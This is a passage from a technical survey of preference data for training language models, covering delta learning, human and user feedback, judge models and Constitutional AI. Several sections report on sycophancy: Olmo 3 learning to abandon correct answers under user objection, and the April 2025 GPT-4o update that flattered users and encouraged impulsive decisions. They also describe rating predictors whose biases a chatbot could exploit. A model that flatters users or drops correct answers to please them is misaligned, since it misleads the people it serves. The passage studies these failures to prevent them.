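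The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and kept the Tülu 3 prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones.

| Benchmark | Rejected model | Chosen model | Tülu 3 before DPO | After delta learning | After DPO on the original Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
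| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |

The pairs generated with only about 6% of the computation did as well as the original ones. The chosen model was twice as good as Tülu at competition mathematics, despite a similar average score, so Tülu's gain on MATH could be ordinary learning from a better model. The IFEval result is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because Tülu gained 7 points even though the chosen model scored 7 points below it. Pairs from two small Llama models also raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the chosen model scored only 75.7.

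Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8).

### Why weaker answers can help

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the chosen response, including its mistakes. Preference training also trains it away from the rejected response, so the effects of mistakes that both responses share largely cancel out. When a larger model wrote the chosen response and a smaller one wrote the rejected response, what remains is whatever the larger model does better.

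Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. In their setting a classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the model in training, $\alpha_c$ the cosine for the model that supplies the chosen labels, and $\alpha_r$ the cosine for the weaker model that supplies the rejected ones. A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. Training can improve the model when

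$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, n > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal. It is positive whenever the chosen labels come from the better of the two models, even if both are poor. The number $n$ measures how much the difference between those two models' errors aligns with the errors of the model being trained.

For example, cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 correspond to accuracies of about 80%, 67% and 60%. The first term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the 80% model can learn from the two less accurate models as long as $n$ is below 0.09. If the errors point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, $n$ is typically about 0.02 in size. Training must also stop before the model picks up too many of the others' errors. Language models are a harder case because they train on much the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be random relative to one another.

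A bigger gap between the two models helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap in scores reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered less once it matched that of Tülu, the model in training. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was far weaker than Tülu, still helped, but less than the size of the gap would predict.

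### Delta learning in Olmo 3

To train Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 needed preference pairs with long reasoning in both responses. Few open models have visible reasoning, so Ai2 could not assemble a varied pool of models. It used Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, both in thinking mode. Ai2 filtered only the chosen responses, since a flawed rejected response can still be a useful contrast.

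In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development version, delta learning raised the average score from 70.3 to 72.9. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the score to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The developers suspect that the model had already trained on better demonstrations and so could gain nothing from imitating these.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct combines 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of responses by 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The paired responses in those conversations differ only in the last turn, so an evaluator doesn't have to weigh a good early answer against a good late one. In development tests, delta-learning pairs alone raised the average score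 from 51.9 to 57.6, GPT-4.1's pairs alone raised it to 57.4, and the two together raised it to 60.4.

### Responses with reasoning or tool use

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied delta learning on mathematical reasoning by training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Response pairs from two small reasoning models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, worked about as well as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using ever stronger models for the chosen responses barely changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved results in science and coding.

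The researchers also tested whether correct final answers explained the gains. They took all the responses from one model and varied whether the chosen and rejected responses were correct. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the mathematics score the most, from about 71.1 to 73.0, and preferring one incorrect solution to another raised it the least, to 71.9. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning steps. But since reversed labels also helped, some of the gain may come from simply training on this kind of text, whichever response is chosen.

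Responses that use tools are harder to compare, because each may include several searches or function calls, and two attempts soon receive different results. Olmo 3 Instruct has 227,579 tool-use examples in its SFT data and none in its preference data. DPO still raised the 7B model's score on factual questions with search tools from 74.2 to 79.8, so training on preference pairs without tool use can still improve performance with tools.

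### A complete recipe: LFM2

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Liquid AI built preference data for a family of small models that run on phones and laptops. The company combined repeated sampling, existing responses from other sources and revision by AI.

1. The developers gathered about 1 million conversations from open and proprietary datasets. Those from instruction datasets came with one response, and those from preference datasets came with two.
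2. They sampled five new responses to each conversation from the SFT version of the model in training, which made six or seven candidates.
3. Several judge models scored every candidate. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.
4. When an existing response tied with one of the model's own, the developers used the model's own, to keep the data close to what the model would write.
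5. For prompts with precise instructions, a larger model then revised the chosen response.
6. Filters removed pairs with low scores, signs of unwanted behaviour or too much text. About 700,000 conversations remained.

Suppose an existing answer scores 8 and the model's five samples score 8, 7, 7, 6 and 4. Ties are resolved in favor of the model's sample, so the sample that scored 8 becomes the chosen response and the one that scored 4 becomes the rejected response. Both are therefore on-policy. If the existing answer had scored 9, it would have been chosen instead. Including existing answers ensures that the chosen response never scores lower than the existing one, even when all five samples are poor.

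Liquid AI also reduced the mismatch by adding chosen responses from the off-policy preference data to the earlier SFT stage, where they made up 8.2% of the 5.39 million examples for most of the models. The model was therefore already more likely to write answers of that kind when preference training began.

### Candidates that are too alike

Using stronger models to generate responses doesn't always improve a preference dataset. When Ai2 updated its older preference recipe with a newer judge and stronger models, the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. The developers think nearly all the responses were good, so the pairs contained little contrast. Including answers from weak models in every set raised the score to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

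Geng and colleagues found that DPO on some close pairs made Tülu worse. In these pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen 2.5 72B and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B version. Both responses were much better than Tülu's own, and training made Tülu less likely to produce either. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers.

### Candidates that differ in the wrong way

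Large models tend to write longer answers than small ones. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write long answers. For chat and longer conversations, Ai2 therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. This filter lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but it made the 7B model better after reinforcement learning.

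Length is only one giveaway. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well any surface feature predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, the accuracy of a rule based on that feature alone is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

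Suppose the chosen response always comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. If the large model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the small one in 20%, a rule that looks only at bullet points, and guesses when both or neither response has them, picks the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. If the responses come from a pool of models, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the rejected response, so bullet points predict the choice less well unless the judge favors them too.

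In one study, researchers kept the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset but replaced its responses with pairs from two models, without using a judge. The original data improved OLMo 2 1B by 4.8 points on average, while the two-model datasets lowered its score by 0.1. Responses from one pair of OLMo 2 models differed very little in length, yet a simple classifier could separate many of the chosen and rejected mathematics answers by formatting alone. Using responses from nine models, again without a judge, helped three of the four models they trained, but the results still fell short of those from judged data.

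These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the OLMo 2 preference data with a single pair of models. The two teams used different generators and trained different models, and neither result explains the other. Olmo 3's mixture of delta-learning and judged pairs looks safer than relying on one pair of models.

Some differences between the models that generate responses can't be seen in any single record. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training Olmo 3 7B on its delta-learning pairs raised the rate from 12% to 35%, and reversing the labels cut it to 0.6%. Only 11 examples in the whole preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.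 Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase of the full dataset, probably because the chosen responses came from many models with different habits.

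## Human judgments as the signal

Most preference data requires someone to decide which response is better. Developers still pay people to do this when no program can check the answer, as when the question is whether a story is engaging. The labels depend on the responses, on who the annotators are, and on the instructions they follow.

### From the instructions to the stored label

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, the source of the record format in the first section, is documented in unusual detail. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report hiring more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for languages other than English.

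An annotator first decides whether to skip the task, for example because it contains someone's personal data or asks for medical advice. Otherwise, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The annotator then compares the responses on a six-step scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, and explains the preference in a sentence or two. Annotators may look up facts online but may not use AI tools.

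Overall helpfulness counts most in the comparison, followed by correctness and then clarity. Length and complexity mainly break ties. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong beats one that names England and gets both details right, even though it contains more mistakes.

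Three to five people judge each pair independently. Suppose five people compare the two replies to the professor and give scores of −2, −2, −3, 1 and 3. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most, which are −2, −2 and −3. They would drop the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points, or if any annotator had called both responses invalid. The average is −2.33, so the stored label is −2. The label doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the rude reply. Pairs that average out to 0 stay in the dataset, but the researchers don't train reward models on them.

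The written reasons give some idea of what drove the choices. About half contain words related to correctness, about half contain words related to coherence, and 31% mention length. For code, 38% mention length, which the researchers attribute to the extra instructions they gave code annotators.

InstructGPT is a more serious example of how instructions matter. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one used to test the finished model.

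### Ratings, choices and rankings

HelpSteer3-Preference collects both ratings and comparisons. Its predecessor, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe, used ratings alone.

| Format | What the annotator records | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score for each response | HelpSteer2: five qualities, each from 0 to 4 | People use the scale differently |
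| Choice | Which of two responses is better | Side-by-side answers in a chat service | A narrow win looks the same as a clear one |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and by how much | HelpSteer3-Preference: −3 to 3 | "Much better" means different things to different people |
| Full ranking | The order of several responses | InstructGPT: four to nine responses | One slip affects several pairs |

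Developers can turn ratings into rankings but can't recover ratings from rankings, which is an argument for collecting ratings. However, people use rating scales very differently. In a study of aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. When the annotators compared pairs instead, their individual rankings were slightly closer to the group's, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. This gain may not carry over to chatbot answers. For HelpSteer2, annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep the scores consistent.

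Graded preferences have a similar problem. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave scores near −2 or 2, while Translated's scores clustered around 0. The researchers suspect that the contractors trained their staff differently, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier. Lambert notes that developers often reduce the grades to a simple choice between two responses before training a reward model, as Anthropic did with an early eight-step scale.

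Full rankings produce the most pairs per prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so InstructGPT's rankings of 4 to 9 responses produce 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ranking nine responses is much faster than making 36 separate comparisons, but it provides less information because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, whereas 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes. One mistake can also affect several pairs, since putting the best of nine responses last reverses eight of them.

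Because of this overlap, InstructGPT's researchers trained the reward model on all the pairs from a prompt together. They averaged the loss over those pairs, so a prompt with nine responses has no more weight than one with four. Processing the pairs together also saves computation, because the reward model scores each response only once. Nine responses require nine scores, while processing their 36 pairs separately would require 72.

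### What agreement implies about accuracy

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that one response really is better and that each annotator picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

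With $a = 0.73$, $p$ is about 0.84, so each labeller picks the better response about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right about 93% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would match a single labeller's choices only 84% of the time, because the labeller would be wrong on the rest. The 72% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models should therefore be compared with 84% rather than 100%.

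Ouyang and colleagues chose their labellers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a screening test, with a rough cutoff of 75%. A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group did (77%). Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training data. The gap was small, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared rather than individual quirks.

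The HelpSteer datasets use a different measure, a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same item, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average expected if their scores were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the differences are squared, a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. Kappa can't be compared directly with a percentage such as InstructGPT's 73%.

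| Kappa for each HelpSteer2 rating | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and more checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this improvement came from better work. The researchers settled unclear cases, such as how to judge an answer to a vague prompt, and the contractor had at least two people review each annotation. But some of it came from removing disagreement. The team added two more annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, kept the three scores that agreed most, and removed annotators who often differed from the rest. The final dataset excluded about half of all annotations.

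HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890, also measured after filtering. Keeping only the scores that agree most raises measured agreement, even when the judgments are random. If five annotators each chose between two responses by coin toss, at least three would always match, so the three that agree most would be unanimous. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, but 0.890 still overstates how closely two new annotators would agree.

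The filtered data trains good reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, a model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's older HH-RLHF data, which has more than ten times as many pairs. HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger models, and its reward model learned from ratings rather than choices, so filtering explains only part of the difference.

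### When disagreement is not error

The 84% estimate assumes that every disagreement is a mistake. If nobody made mistakes, but 84% of people preferred one response and 16% preferred the other, two people chosen at random would again agree 73% of the time. A majority vote would then remove the preferences of the 16% instead of removing errors.

Asking the same people again helps separate the two cases, because a firm preference should stay the same after a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. The sample is small, but people who contradict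 themselves this often will also disagree with others through inconsistency alone.

Other disagreements have a clear cause. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies 100 disagreements from each of two datasets, one of them HelpSteer2. Some annotators preferred different formats, and some requests were a matter of taste. Refusals were another common cause, including cases where both responses refused and the annotators disagreed about which did it better. The usual release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, which makes it less useful for learning where people differ.

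### Who the annotators are

About 85% of the annotators for HelpSteer3's general prompts were in the United States, Britain and Canada. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey, most were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to record who prefers what. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and collected 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The researchers gave no guidelines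 on what makes a good answer because they wanted participants' own views.

In PRISM, the best model depended on who gave the ratings. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot. A more reliable result is that even when the most popular model was among the answers shown, it was the top choice of Americans in the study only 45% of the time. Choosing a model by men's ratings alone also tended to give other people a model they liked less. PRISM covers only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated.

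Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and more multilingual. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons, collected from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can study how opinions vary on a single prompt. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices.

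Before building the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had picked to express different values. For example, a reply to someone grieving a loss might offer religious comfort or secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every country. But the usual English answers of 21 language models nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey probably exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers, since most of its options were chosen to differ in values.

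It also shows a limit of better recruitment, which is that annotators can't choose an answer that no model wrote. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Training on such sets also made it much easier to steer models toward particular values, although GPT-4o picked the preferred answers in that experiment.

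### Biases that annotators share

Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A bias that most annotators share does not, and it can even raise agreement.

The correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness rating was 0.20 in the original HelpSteer data from 2023 and 0.08 in HelpSteer2, where length accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In PRISM, longer answers scored higher even though the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words. Longer answers may deserve higher ratings because they contain more of what the user needs. Even small preferences can have a large effect in training, as Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings showed.

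PRISM participants gave lower scores to answers with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to refusals. Answers with numbered lists or a closing question scored higher. Together with length, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Participants may have preferred a confident manner, but a disclaimer can also take the place of useful content, so the scores are weak evidence that people prefer confidence for its own sake.

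Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that a model can pick up from human preference data. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of truth. Sycophancy is hard to prevent because developers seldom think to mention it in their instructions. One proposal is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the responses. That person has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at the author, but has to guess what the author wanted.

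The order of the responses could also influence annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators showed almost no overall preference for the first or second response.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Users know what they wanted, and their feedback costs almost nothing to collect. Some chat services show two answers and ask which is better, which directly produces a preference pair. In Lambert's example from ChatGPT, the two answers are so similar that the choice between them would be mostly noise. More often, a service puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. These ratings don't come in pairs, so developers must either use a training method that accepts separate good and bad examples or train a model to predict the ratings.

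Few people press feedback buttons to help the developer, and those who do are not a random sample. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback tools in 32 AI products and found that many were hard to locate or unclearly worded. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the thumbs ratings in an October 2024 sample from Anthropic's Claude were positive, and warns that rated conversations may differ from typical ones. Users also can't always tell whether an answer is true, and nobody pays them to check.

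### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. The next day, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

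OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and explained that the update had added a new reward signal based on thumbs data, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse.

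OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed to the problem is unknown. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left OpenAI, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

User feedback also helped the update pass its final checks. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. A small user trial had good results, and OpenAI chose to launch. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If users like flattery, these trials will favour the same fault that training on their ratings encourages. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

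### Using user feedback more carefully

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in commercial use, explains in more detail why thumbs make a poor training target. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions were useful for comparing versions of the chatbot, and largely agreed with a reward model trained on preferences. But the developers found four biases that a chatbot could exploit:

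- Users often skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- Some kinds of request, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive ratings from others, such as image generation. The predictor can score well just by recognising the request.
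- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids the third bias because both respond to the same type of request. After an experiment with direct training failed, the developers kept the predictions only as an extra score for ranking sampled responses.

Users also give feedback in their own words, for instance by pointing out an error in an answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that this feedback contains information a model can't work out for itself. The researchers extracted such feedback from conversations and had a model revise its answers using either the feedback or only the conversation. They then checked automatically whether the revision had fixed the problem.

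Written reactions are often ambiguous, so the system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first asks a language model whether each one is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, thanks for the effort and silence don't count. The model then scores only the clear verdicts, giving 100 if the result was exactly right, 80 if it was acceptable, 20 if one part missed the request and 0 if it was wrong.

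## Model judgments as the signal

Careful human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers use software for much of the judging. These software judges differ in what they receive, what they return and where they incur costs.

| Evaluator | Receives | Returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and one response | One number | Comparisons to train it on; after that, one quick pass per response |
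| Judge model scoring separate qualities | A prompt, one or more responses and a written scale for each quality | A score for each quality, often with reasons | A large model has to read everything and write out its reasons |
| Judge model comparing responses | A prompt and two responses, sometimes with a principle to apply | A choice, or a probability for each response | One run per pair, or two if the order is swapped |
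| Judge model with a checklist | A prompt, a response and requirements written for that prompt | A verdict on each requirement | Writing a new list for every prompt |
| Program | A response and a rule, a known answer or a set of tests | Pass or fail | Writing the check; running it costs almost nothing |

Reward models can be small. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and used one to sort through tens of millions of pairs.

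A general judge model needs no training data of its own, but the results depend on how developers prompt it. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to give separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant, showed it all four responses to a prompt at once, and required it to explain its scores. The dataset has 255,864 responses with four scores each, or more than a million scores in total.

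GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score without seeing the others. On one set of human comparisons kept out of training, a reward model trained with the overall scores predicted 62.0% of people's choices, while one trained with the average of the four separate scores predicted 65.2%. The two models differed little on three other sets. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate qualities are easier to judge, or that seeing the responses side by side keeps the scoring consistent. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

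A checklist, often called a rubric, is more specific. For the email to the professor, it might require an apology, a short reason and a delivery date. Liu and colleagues use a looser version, in which a language model writes down the desirable qualities and a guideline for each prompt before anyone compares the responses. A bad list produces bad labels, but judges can also make mistakes with a good list. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) classifies the mistakes of judges that use rubrics, and it includes a separate category for mistakes the rubric didn't cause.

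Some requirements can be checked without a judge model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used short programs to test whether responses obeyed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". An empty response would pass that test, so the researchers also checked by hand that obeying the rule hadn't spoiled the answer. Software that checks mathematics first has to find the final answer in the text, and the researchers considered this step so unreliable that they verified every mathematics item themselves.

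### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far written principles could replace human labels. They wanted to train a model to decline harmful requests and explain why, without anyone labelling harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, many of them very similar, for producing demonstrations and another 16 for labelling comparisons.

The demonstrations came from a cycle of critique and revision.

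1. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest.
2. The model answered. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a hacking app.
3. The software drew one principle at random and asked the model to criticise its answer in that light. The model pointed out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
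4. The software asked for a rewrite, and the new answer advised against the idea.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated with freshly drawn principles until there were four revisions.
6. The researchers paired each revision with the original prompt, left out the critiques, and ran SFT on a model that had no alignment training. To preserve helpfulness, they added ordinary answers to 135,296 other prompts.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score from a reward model but lowered the helpfulness score. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first.

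To produce the comparisons, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model received the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one randomly chosen principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers took the probabilities this model gave to "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1, so raw probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would become a label of 75% for A.

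A label like this changes what the reward model learns. If $q$ is the label's probability for A, and $d$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss becomes

$$-\,q\log\sigma(d)\;-\;(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$. For a label of 75%, the best gap between the scores is about 1.1. If the label simply says that A won, $q$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however doubtful the judgment was.

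Bai and colleagues got much better results from the graded labels. Letting the judge reason in writing before choosing made it more accurate on test questions, but it usually named the winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped. Without a limit, the final model gave more extreme answers.

The researchers combined the 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning. In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels alone. Training for too long had side effects. For example, the models told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

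The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels. Crowdworkers had produced them earlier, under instructions that probably led them to reward flat refusals. The crowdworkers who compared the finished models were instead told to prefer refusals that came with an explanation. Some of the advantage over human labels may therefore come from this mismatch. Still, with written principles, developers can change the standard by editing a few sentences instead of collecting the labels again.

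### Principles since 2022

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of how Claude should behave and why. According to the company's announcement, Claude uses the document to create training data, including conversations where the document is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings correspond to the revised answers and AI-labelled comparisons of 2022.

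Anthropic wrote its own principles, but developers can also derive them from what other people want, for example by inferring them from existing preference labels. However, many principles can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask what this means, and the preferred one is longer. A model given only the label might infer that people like detail. But the annotators' written reasons were about tone, because the other response asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive.

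Bell and colleagues therefore had a language model turn the written reasons in HelpSteer2 into candidate principles. They grouped similar candidates, summarised each group, and measured how well a judge following each principle could predict the annotators' choices:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{comparisons where the principle is relevant} + 9}$$

Adding 9 to the number of relevant comparisons in the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that gets 70 of 91 relevant comparisons right scores 70%, while one that is right about its only relevant comparison scores 10%. The five best principles went into the constitution. Five more came from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave, since everyday comparisons seldom involve rare but serious harms.

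Of 51 people who compared this constitution with one inferred from HelpSteer2's labels alone, 41 preferred it for their own use. The PRISM principles may explain much of this preference. All 70 written answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those themes are far more common in PRISM than in HelpSteer2. The study didn't test a constitution based on annotators' reasons alone.

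The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on each constitution, following the 2022 recipe but with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. After a critique-and-revision stage, the model answered each of 4,000 prompts twice, at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. GPT-4.1 mini chose between the two answers using a random principle. It could not choose in 24 cases, which left 3,976 preference pairs for the new constitution. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harm, 11% of answers from the model trained on the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. The researchers classified the answers themselves, so an independent check would be useful.

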